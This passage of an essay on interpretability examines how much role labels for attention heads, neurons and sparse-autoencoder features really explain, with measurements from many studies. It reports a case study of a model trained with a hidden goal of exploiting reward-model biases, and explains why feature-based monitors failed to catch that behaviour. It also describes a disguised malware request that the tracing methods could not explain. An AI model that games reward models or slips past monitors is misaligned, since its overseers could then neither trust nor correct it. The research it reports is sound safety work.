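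The 98% figure is a share of the 1,000 tokens where removing the head did the most damage, so it doesn't measure what the head does on other tokens.

### The most thorough account of one head

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues tried to explain what one head does across the whole range of text that GPT-2 small was trained on. They chose head 7 in layer 10, one of the two negative name movers in the name circuit, and concluded that it stops the model from repeating words too readily. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" as the next word. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the "love" already in the text and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war".

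The researchers first looked for this mechanism in the head's weights. They calculated how attending to each token in GPT-2's vocabulary would change the scores of all tokens, and for 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. A similar calculation for attention found that predicting a given token would make the head attend most strongly to that same token in 95.7% of cases.

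To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that output they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own score. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

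effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head mean-ablated)

Both divergences are averages over a large collection of web text. The result was 76.9%. Most of the shortfall comes from the head's output. Restricting only the attention preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only the output preserved 81.1%. So the head usually attends where the label predicts, but it also does something there besides lowering the score of the word it finds.

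The explained share rose from 76.9% overall to 88.1% on the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most. That is a good sign, since the label could easily have described the head well only when the head had little effect. The mean-ablation baseline also made 76.9% harder to reach than many other figures in the literature.

The figure covers only the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of its effect on the loss but leaves out what it passes to later components. McDougall and colleagues also can't predict precisely when the head will suppress a word or how strongly. They said that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the most comprehensive description of a component's complete role in a language model. It took a full paper to describe one head out of 144, and almost a quarter of that head's direct effect remained unexplained.

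### Labelling every neuron

One way to reduce this effort is to automate the labelling. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 samples of text with one neuron's activation at each token and had it write a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A language model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and the explanation's score depended on how well the predictions matched the real ones.

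OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of these explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, the level at which an explanation accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. The researchers said that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. They also warned that even a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation, so it might fail on unfamiliar text, and that it does not cover the neuron's effect on the rest of the network.

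*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the labels more strictly. It checked whether a neuron was active on all the text that matched its label and on no other text, and whether the neuron had a causal role in how the model handled the concept. Even for the labels with the most confident scores, error rates were high and the neurons had little causal effect.

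Later automated methods describe groups of components instead of single neurons. *ADAG* (2026) groups the neurons behind particular answers by Llama 3.1 8B, then has another language model summarise what drives each group and how the group affects the output. The 2023 explanations left out effects on the output. The total to be explained also differs, because *ADAG* describes the components behind selected answers, while the 2023 project tried to describe every neuron.

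### Loss recovered

Researchers who work with sparse autoencoders usually report coverage as a share of performance. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers. To evaluate each one, they replaced the layer's real output with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the language model's loss. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better.

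loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_SAE is the loss with the autoencoder in place, and L_zero is the loss when the layer's output is set to zero. An autoencoder that copies the layer's output perfectly scores 100%, and one that always outputs zero scores 0%.

The scores ranged from 75% in a layer of Gemma-2B to 99% in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Kissane and colleagues also examined 30 random features from each autoencoder and judged how many a person could interpret.

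| Model and layer | Loss recovered | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 1 | 78% | 87% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 11 | 89% | 63% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 75% | 66% |

Layer 11 of GPT-2 has a higher loss recovered than layer 1 but fewer interpretable features. This can happen because loss recovered doesn't depend on labels, so a feature that no one can interpret contributes to the score in the same way as one with an obvious meaning. Recovering 89% of the loss therefore doesn't mean that we understand 89% of what a layer does.

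The formula can also make the autoencoder look better than it is, because zeroing an activation may damage the model far more than losing the information in it would. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0, the autoencoder raises it to 3.5 and zeroing raises it to 13.0. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.5/10, or 95%. If replacing the activation with its average raises the loss only to 4.0, the same autoencoder scores 1 − 0.5/1, or 50%, against that baseline.

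*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) makes this criticism of zero ablation in the residual stream and gives an example from GPT-4. An autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual formula, but GPT-4 with this autoencoder in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The attention autoencoders are scored with the same formula, though the distortion is probably smaller for them because zeroing one layer's attention output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact.

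Loss recovered can also improve while the features themselves get worse. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a tenfold increase in the training budget raised loss recovered from 97.2% to 97.7%, while the score for avoiding feature absorption fell from 0.892 to 0.809. Absorption occurs when a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a more general one. A feature that looks like "US cities" might then be inactive on New York, and its label would be wrong there.

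### How often an explanation works

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model takes to produce one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds these graphs by training a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers with features that people can interpret more easily. The features become nodes, and the connections show how strongly each influences the next. Wherever the imitation differs from the model, the paper adds an "error node", which makes up the difference but has no interpretation.

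Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one successful case, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contained an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

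The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough estimate, and they chose the prompts themselves, so the share could be quite different for users' prompts. They write that even in the successful cases their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the 25% is the share of prompts with a useful partial explanation.

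Ameisen and colleagues took a more objective measure on a smaller, 18-layer model. They replaced all of its feed-forward layers with the imitation, without error correction, and checked whether the most likely next token stayed the same. It did on 50% of a varied set of prompts, restricted to those where the model was right but less than 80% confident. Excluding the easy cases makes the test harder, but because the set also excludes the model's mistakes, the 50% doesn't measure how well the method explains errors.

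Even within a single graph, coverage depends on how it is measured. For one prompt, the graph scored 0.80 for "completeness", which gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs come mostly from features. It scored 0.61 for "replacement", which rewards explanations that run through features all the way. An older type of imitation scored 0.78 and 0.37 on the same prompt. Reporting only completeness would make the two methods look almost equal.

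The worst gaps may appear on the prompts that matter most for safety, since attackers have good reason to write unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for password-stealing malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how it had recognised the request. They suggest that the imitation works poorly on this prompt because the prompt is so unlike typical text.

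The original method also treats attention patterns as given. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked 1945 in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. In 2026 Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, began to offer graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, that cover both attention and feed-forward layers. These graphs use a method from the research group OpenMOSS.

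A small denominator can make an explanation look worse. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces features in image generators and reports the share of a target feature's activity that each graph fails to account for. This share averaged 25% for FLUX.1[dev] and 61% for SD3.5-medium. Much of the difference arises because SD3.5-medium's features are far weaker, so a tiny absolute error becomes a large percentage. In the 35 of SD3.5-medium's 80 graphs without this problem, the median was 26.5%. Zero ablation has the opposite effect, making an explanation look better by enlarging the denominator.

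### What a list of heads leaves out

Most of the taxonomies so far label attention heads, which hold the smaller part of a transformer's weights. In the standard design, the attention sublayer has four square matrices of size d × d, where d is the length of the residual stream vector. They produce the queries, keys, values and output. The feed-forward sublayer has two matrices of size d × 4d. Ignoring a few small terms, that gives

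attention: 4d² weights  
feed-forward: 8d² weights

so two-thirds of each layer's weights are in the feed-forward part. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models whose heads received cognitive labels in *Cognitive Mirrors*, the share is about 81%, because its heads share keys and values and its feed-forward sublayer is wider.

The feed-forward layers clearly do a lot, since the name circuit fails without most of them. Their share of the weights wouldn't be enough to show this, because a large matrix could in principle have little effect on behaviour. A taxonomy could correctly label every attention head in an ordinary model and still leave what the feed-forward layers contribute unexplained.

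Studies that label neurons cover only a small part of the feed-forward layers. Han and colleagues selected 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks. That is at most 4.6% of all neurons, if none was selected twice, so at least 95% have no assigned role.

A taxonomy can cover every head and still describe each one poorly. Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles, so a single label per head would usually omit some of what the head does.

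### Rare failures

Suppose researchers can explain 95% of a system's outputs and can see that each of those outputs was safe. Suppose also that the system fails harmfully once in every 10,000 outputs. A million outputs will then include 100 failures and 50,000 outputs that no one can explain. The 100 failures can all be among the unexplained outputs, where they would make up only one in 500.

In general, coverage limits the failure rate as follows:

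failure rate ≤ (1 − coverage) + coverage × (failure rate among explained outputs)

If no explained output is a failure, 95% coverage guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 5%, which is 500 times the example's rate of one in 10,000. To guarantee that rate by coverage alone, researchers would have to explain 99.99% of outputs. None of the methods above comes close to this on realistic inputs.

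There is reason to expect the unexplained outputs to contain a disproportionate share of the 100 failures. Researchers develop and test their explanations mainly on typical text and on tasks that the model does well, while many dangerous failures involve unusual inputs. The scrambled malware request, for example, was an unusual prompt for which the explanation was poor. If the failures were spread evenly instead, 95 of them would be among the outputs that researchers can explain, and studying those outputs would probably expose the problem.

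Averages such as loss recovered can hide rare failures even more effectively. An autoencoder might be perfect except on one token in 10,000, where it raises the loss by 5, making the right token about 150 times less probable. The average loss would rise by only 0.0005. If zero ablation raises the loss by 10, the loss recovered would be 99.995%. Ordinary testing can also miss rare failures, but a long run of tests without a failure at least puts a statistical limit on how common they are.

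### When partial coverage is enough

One good reply in defence of role labels is that researchers can rule out a particular harm without understanding the whole model. If every route to the harm passes through one mechanism that they understand, the rest of the model can remain unexplained. They would then need to show that there is no other route, which is more manageable than achieving 99.99% coverage.

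A case study by Lindsey and colleagues shows both the promise and the difficulty of this approach. They examined a model whose earlier training had given it a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong and ended poems with an extra verse about having written a poem. The researchers found and suppressed a group of features that represent these biases.

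- The probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to about 12%.
- After a question about law schools, 42% of the model's continuations had told the user to call 9-1-1 and 56% had encouraged the user to vote. These shares fell to 6% and 0%, in a sample of 50.
- When the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, the bias features contributed only weakly. Stronger pathways ran through ordinary recipe features. Pushing the bias features in the negative direction still changed the answer to "vegetables".

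The mechanism is real and important, but it isn't the only route to the biased behaviour. A developer who had seen only the voting result might have concluded that the features fully controlled the hidden goal, and would have missed the separate route to the chocolate behaviour. A monitor also couldn't detect misbehaviour just by checking whether these features were active, because they were active in every conversation, including those where the model did nothing wrong.

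To show that a safety-relevant mechanism lies inside the explained part, researchers would need to suppress it and find that the harm almost disappears, including on prompts they didn't use to find the mechanism. Suppressing an equal number of unrelated features should leave the harm in place. They would then need to try hard to produce the harm with the mechanism still suppressed, since each success would reveal another route. Tracing known failures and checking how much of the influence comes from error nodes would also help. The extra verse would fail the first of these tests, because a 12% chance of the unwanted behaviour is far from zero.

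Lindsey and colleagues see a very significant likelihood that their method would miss important safety-relevant computation. They write that searching a model and finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that the model is not dangerous. A discovery like the hidden goal carries more weight, because it can give a developer a reason to withhold a model even when most of it remains unexplained.

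## When one component has several roles

A single label for a polysemantic component leaves out some of what the component does. This causes the most trouble when someone acts on the label, for example by removing an attention head because of the one job it appears to do.

### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can use these extra directions to store features, but this causes some interference, so when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too.

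A small case shows how this works. Suppose two neurons have to record three features, A, B and C, each of which is either on or off. Give the features directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)  
B = (−0.5, 0.87)  
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The neurons' activations are the sum of the directions of the features that are on. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching entry in that feature's direction, adds the results and sets any negative total to zero.

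| Features on | Activations of the two neurons | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when one feature is on, too weak when two are on, and useless when all three are on. If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on together for only 0.7% of inputs. Giving A and B a neuron each and leaving out C would lose C on the 5% of inputs where it is on. But if each feature is on half the time, two or more are on together for half of all inputs.

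Neither neuron in this example has a single role. The first responds to all three features, and the second responds to B and C in opposite ways.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports this behaviour in small networks trained on artificial data. One network had two dimensions to represent five features of varying importance. When the features were always on, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five.

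"Toy Models of Superposition" found that small models tended to represent features that never occurred together as opposite directions along the same dimension. If real models do something similar, a researcher who studies a component on one kind of text is unlikely to see its other roles.

The researchers warn that it is very unclear how far their results generalise to real networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list superposition among the field's hypotheses. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that superposition may explain only some polysemantic neurons. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a network's random initial weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when it has more neurons than features.

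Attention heads may not need superposition to have several roles. A head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers per position, while a neuron outputs one, so the head could use separate directions for different roles.

### Reading all 144 heads of GPT-2 small

Kissane and colleagues based their estimate that at least 90% of GPT-2 small's heads are polysemantic on the features their sparse autoencoders had found. The autoencoder for each layer works on the outputs of the layer's 12 heads, laid end to end. The direction of each feature therefore has 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much of the feature that head writes:

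share of feature i due to head k = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / (‖dᵢ₁‖ + ... + ‖dᵢ,₁₂‖)

where dᵢₖ is the slice of feature i that belongs to head k. For each head, they took the ten features with the highest shares. One of the researchers then inspected these by hand, looking at the passages where each feature was most active and the words it made more likely, and judged whether the ten belonged together.

| Judgement | Heads |
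|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| Two clear groups | 4 |
| Several unrelated roles | 118 |

The 90% includes every head outside the first row. If the eight heads with minor exceptions count as having a single role, the figure falls to 85%.

Kissane and colleagues call their result a lower bound. They reason that one unrelated feature is enough to show that a head has a second role, while ten related features are only weak evidence that it has just one, since the eleventh might be different. But they also say the figure could be too high, because the autoencoder may have learned a misleading feature or the reader may have missed a pattern that the ten features share.

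The answer also depends on how broadly a role is defined. All ten features of head 10 in layer 5 track the topic of the text and promote words that fit it. The annotator counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but the researchers note that it could plausibly be a general "context" head with a single role. The 90% figure is therefore better read as a rough estimate than a lower bound.

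The top features of head 10.2 (head 2 in layer 10) suggested two very different jobs. One was copying digits, as when "Image 2/8" is followed later by "Image 5/8". The other was completing web addresses, such as the string of characters after "pic.twitter.com/". To check this head without using autoencoders, the researchers built a test set for each job and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Removing head 10.2 increased the loss most on both sets.

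This is good evidence that head 10.2 has two roles, and it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of features. But it covers only one of the 130 heads, so the overall estimate still rests mainly on the manual inspection.

### Heads that count and complete acronyms

A component can also pass a demanding test for one role and still have a second role that its label leaves out. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, studied heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". Their test used eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. They passed each item through the model's first feed-forward layer and then the head's weights, and checked whether the next item in the sequence scored highest. To be labelled a successor head, a head had to succeed on more than half of the items. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

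The researchers then studied how the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B behaves in ordinary text. They drew 128 random passages from a large text collection and found the places where removing the head's direct contribution to the output made the model's prediction worse. Continuing a sequence accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit, and another 28.7% fitted none of their categories. The rest came from copying an earlier word, predicting an item further along a sequence than the next one, and completing acronyms. For example, the head helps to produce "MR" after "Medical Research Council Technology (".

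The original test could not have revealed the acronym role because it contained only sequences. More sequences or a higher pass mark would not have helped. Gould and colleagues found the role only by starting from ordinary text and asking where the head was useful.

They also note that the two jobs can arise at the same point in a text. Either "Second" or "FLC" could follow "the First Limited Corporation". That doesn't fit well with the toy-model picture, in which features share space mainly when they rarely occur together.

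Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads in InternLM2-1.8B that attend to one word of a related pair and make the other more likely, as with "pen" and "writing". They tested three grammatical relations, such as verb and object, and seven relations of meaning, such as part and whole, and recorded which head had the strongest effect for each example. Each relation had about 5 to 15 heads that came up often, and some heads came up for several relations. The researchers call this a many-to-many mapping between relations and heads.

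They suggest that the relations may not be mutually exclusive within the model. A head that appears under both "subject" and "object" might do one broader job that helps with both. Such a head would have only one role despite its two labels, unlike head 10.2, whose two roles are hard to cover with one useful description.

### Why 18% and 90% are different measurements

In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure for overlap in models that process images and text. They defined eight functions, including recognising objects, recalling facts and mathematical reasoning, then trained a separate probe for every combination of head and function and labelled the heads whose probes were most accurate. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the labelled heads served more than one function.

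Some of the other 82% of labelled heads may also have several roles, because the study counts overlap only among its eight functions. A head that does mathematical reasoning and also completes web addresses would count as having one role. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their eight functions may not cover everything the models can do. Kissane and colleagues had no fixed list, so any unrelated feature among a head's top ten could count as evidence of another role. They also included every head in the model, while the 18% is a share of labelled heads only.

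The 18% also depends on how many heads receive labels. In their masking experiments, the researchers label the top 10% of heads for each function. If they used the same cut-off here, random labelling would give about 33% of labelled heads more than one function. An overlap of 18% would then support their claim that the functions rely on partly separate heads. With a 1% cut-off, however, random overlap would be about 3.5%, and with a 20% cut-off, about 60%.

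In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) looked for overlap in the roles of attention heads across languages and translation problems. They studied cases where the right translation depends on context, such as choosing the gender of a German pronoun. They forced a head to put 99% of its attention from the ambiguous word onto a relevant word, and checked whether the model chose the right translation more often. Testing every combination would have taken too much compute, so they used gradients to pick the most promising ones. They covered 50 scenarios across four models and four target languages.

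Every model had at least one "general-purpose" head that helped with different relations, languages and kinds of ambiguity. For one of these, head 18-6 in EuroLLM 1.7B, forcing its attention onto the relevant word raised accuracy on a German pronoun test from 83.1% by up to 3 percentage points.

These results show what a head can contribute when researchers redirect its attention, which may differ from what it normally does. Maka and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a head can have a function: it attends to a certain relation, the model's performance depends on its doing so, or the model would perform better if it did so more. A head can have a function in one sense but not the others. Head 14-9 in the same model, for example, attends strongly to the source-language version of the ambiguous word, but changing that attention did not significantly affect accuracy. The number of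 roles a head has therefore depends on which sense researchers use.

### "At least this" and "only this"

A successful test of a role label shows that a component has that role, but doesn't rule out others. Ruling them out requires evidence about everything else the component might do on the inputs the model will receive, and none of the labelling methods described so far provides that.

Knowing one of a component's roles is enough for some purposes. If a model miscopies digits, a developer who knows that head 10.2 helps copy them can start by looking there, whatever else the head does.

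Removing a head based on a correct label can still be a mistake. Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from inventing web addresses and learns that head 10.2, labeled a "URL head", completes them. Removing it might reduce the number of fake links, but it would also interfere with copying digits. In a summary of a medical record, a wrong digit could do more harm than a dead link.

The word "specific" in a label can encourage this mistake. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) reports masking a model's heads and sorting them into English-specific, Hindi-specific, language-agnostic and miscellaneous ones. The comparison involved only two languages, so it can't show whether the Hindi-specific heads also help with French or with computer code. A company with only English-speaking users therefore can't conclude from this that those heads are safe to remove.

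Masking labelled heads has had side effects in experiments. When Jiang and colleagues masked the language recall heads of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model got right only 16.7% of the mathematical steps it had previously answered correctly. Some of this damage may have come from earlier mistakes, because the model's own answers were part of the input to later steps. Some "recall" heads may also help with mathematics directly. As Kadem and Zheng point out, ablating a head with several functions disrupts all of them at once, so we can't tell from the result which function was responsible.

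The developer's best option is to remove the head and test the model on a wide range of tasks. Good results would be evidence that the removal is safe, but that evidence would come from the model's behaviour. The developer would have used the label only to choose which head to remove. The tests could still miss a role that the head performs rarely.

### Labelling features instead of heads

Many researchers therefore conclude that heads and neurons are the wrong things to label. If a head's output mixes several features, they can use a sparse autoencoder to separate the features and label those instead. For head 10.2, they would label digit copying and web addresses separately rather than label the head.

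This can make labels much more precise. Kissane and colleagues examined a feature in a two-layer model that predicts "board" when a word such as "blackboard" has appeared earlier and "black" comes up again. When the feature was strongly active, the text almost always fitted the pattern. This check directly tests "only this", which is rarely done for attention heads. In a million tokens, they also found 68 places where the text fitted the pattern but the feature was inactive, and in these "board" was clearly not the right prediction.

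Features also helped them fill a gap in the GPT-2 name circuit. Wang and colleagues had left open how the induction heads' signal represents the position of the repeated name. The features suggested that it records whether the name came before or after the word "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of the two layers that contain the induction heads with outputs from altered prompts. Changing all the names and adding filler text, while keeping the order around "and", preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. (Both figures are relative to setting the outputs to zero.)

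The same autoencoders worked poorly on the later layers, which contain the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, so the researchers could not describe the whole circuit in terms of features.

An autoencoder's output never matches the original activation exactly, so a full account of an activation has two parts:

activation = sum of active features + error

A sparse autoencoder represents an activation as a sum of features, a constant and an error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the error has a good deal of structure, so it may be less safe to ignore than small random noise would be. In autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they could predict about half of the error from the original activation with a simple linear formula. This half probably includes features that the autoencoder has not yet learned.

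The part they couldn't predict this way is more worrying for anyone hoping to label everything. In the middle layers they studied closely, it stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, as long as the number of active features stayed about the same. It also affected the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest. Larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones, so the gaps in the labels are likely to recur in certain kinds of text.

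Training an autoencoder on more relevant text can reduce its error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares autoencoders trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones for the same model, Gemma 2 9B. The clinical autoencoders had a smaller error, and that error contained less linear structure that an autoencoder could in principle have learned. A developer who knows where a system will operate can therefore get better feature labels for that setting, but some error remains.

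### Which features exist depends on the dictionary

Researchers have to choose the size of an autoencoder's dictionary, which is the number of features it can learn. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough dictionary would produce a definitive list of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made up of features that can't be divided further.

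The researchers compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 small. In the dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the one with 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information.

A larger dictionary can replace features as well as add them. Imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. Training rewards autoencoders for using few features at a time, so it favours the nine combinations even though they contain no new information. A researcher looking for "blue" would find one feature in the small dictionary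 and three in the large one, each for a different blue shape.

Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, where guessing would get 20%. The parts are informative, but they accounted for only 55% of the variation in the feature directions. Many features in large dictionaries seem to be at least partly combinations of simpler ones.

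Other problems make the labels even less stable. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that many of the features a larger dictionary adds are narrower versions of existing ones, and lists feature absorption as another problem. Barez and colleagues also list instability across random seeds among the known failures, meaning that two autoencoders of the same size can learn different features from the same model.

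Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task. That is sensible for research, where a useful set of features doesn't have to be the only possible one, but it's harder to accept in a safety argument that relies on a feature being absent. Someone who searched only the 768-feature dictionary would have found no feature for "make sure", although the model's activations contained the information.

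## Whether a role holds across inputs

The third step in the argument from labels to trust is that a role found on one set of inputs also holds on others. Most labels are based on an average over a dataset, which can hide that a component performs its role on some inputs but not others.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a researcher gives a label to any head whose average score for a role is at least 0.9. One head scores 0.9 on every input. Another scores 1 on 90% of inputs and 0 on the rest, so its average is the same:

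0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

Both heads get the label, but only the second stops doing the job on some inputs. If those inputs make up 10% of the benchmark but 60% of what a deployed system receives, the second head's average falls to 0.4 in deployment, while the first head's stays at 0.9. Reporting the lowest scores along with the average would tell the two heads apart.

Pande and colleagues found that a few extreme inputs could also raise a head's average score enough to give it a role that the data didn't support. One head's average sieve bias was above their threshold of 3, but its scores varied so much between inputs that a significance test could not confirm that the true average was above 3.

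Their test solves only part of the problem because it is still a test of the average. A head could have a sieve bias of 1 (no preference) on 80% of inputs and 15 on the other 20%. Its average would be 3.8, with a standard error of about 0.18 over 1,000 inputs, so it would pass easily despite showing no sign of the role on 80% of inputs.

### Retrieval heads from one token to the next

Researchers usually identify retrieval heads by ranking heads on how often they copy from the prompt over many texts. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, looked at single tokens instead. They hid a sentence giving a "magic word", which was a random string of characters, in a long document and asked the model for the word. At each step of the answer, they counted a head as a retrieval head if it met two conditions:

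- the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence
- that token was the same as the one the model was about to produce

In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads met both conditions at each step. Over the experiment, 238 of the model's 1,024 heads met both at least once.

Lin and colleagues compared the heads active at each step with a fixed list, the 20 heads that ranked highest on average. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

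Jaccard index = number of heads in both sets / number of heads in at least one set

The index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Two sets of 20 heads that share 10 score 10/30, or 0.33. Across five models, the average overlap with the fixed list ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. The overlap between consecutive steps was 0.28 to 0.51, so the active heads change a good deal even within a single answer.

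The overlap with the fixed list looks low partly because the two sets differ in size. If 13 heads are active and all of them are on a list of 20, the index is only 13/20, or 0.65. The table compares the reported overlaps with the highest possible values given the average number of active heads.

| Model | Active heads per step | Overlap with top 20 | Highest possible | Overlap with top 100 | Highest possible |
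|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.124 | 0.130 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.096 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.180 | 0.202 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

When the fixed list grows to 100 heads, the overlap falls but is still 89% to 99% of its maximum, which is what we would see if nearly all the active heads were on the list. Lin and colleagues conclude from the fall that even a broad list misses most of the active heads, but the results better support the view that each model has a stable pool of retrieval heads, with different members retrieving at different tokens. A list of 20 is too short to cover the pool. At a typical step in Llama-3.1-8B, it would contain about 8 or 9 of the 13 active heads.

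The researchers also ran a masking experiment. At each step they let the model choose a token, discarded it, masked the active heads (those that had met the two conditions), and had the model choose again. For comparison, they masked the same number of heads on average, taken either from the top of the fixed list or at random. Masking the active heads made Llama-3.1-8B fail at almost every combination of document length and hidden-sentence position. Masking fixed-list or random heads made it fail at only some combinations.

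This shows that the model depends on the heads that are copying at a given moment. It's weaker evidence against fixed lists, because the comparison favours the active heads. The researchers picked those heads after seeing which token the model was about to produce, and they masked more heads at steps where more were active. They didn't use this information in the other conditions.

In a more practical test, Lin and colleagues had models answer questions using only the passages that five chosen heads attended to. Llama-3.1-8B got an F1 score (a measure of how closely answers match the correct ones) of 0.56 when the heads were chosen again at each step, compared with 0.51 for a fixed five. The fixed five did better in Llama-3.2-3B (0.54 to 0.50), and the difference was less than 0.02 in the other three models. A fixed list can be good enough for some purposes, but it's riskier for methods that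 save memory by discarding stored context for heads with low average scores, because a head that rarely retrieves may still be needed when it does.

### Role counts under a different prompt order

Reordering a prompt can change components' labels even when the content stays the same. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave four models short logic problems, such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is". The facts came before the logical expression in half of the prompts and after it in the rest.

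The study sorted the important attention heads into three roles. Splitting heads attend to the commas between parts of the prompt. Transmission heads gather information within a part and move it to the part's last token. Fact-retrieval heads attend to the words "True" and "False". The table gives the number of heads in each role, in that order.

| Model | Facts first | Expression first |
|---|---|---|
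| Qwen3-8B | 66 / 129 / 175 | 116 / 114 / 167 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87 / 169 / 217 | 170 / 142 / 200 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 119 / 106 / 98 | 139 / 146 / 92 |
| Mistral-7B | 118 / 99 / 97 | 123 / 109 / 75 |

In Qwen3-8B, the number of splitting heads rose by three-quarters, but Chen and colleagues emphasise that all three roles appear in every model under both orders. They take this as evidence that the organisation belongs to the model and doesn't depend on the prompt's layout.

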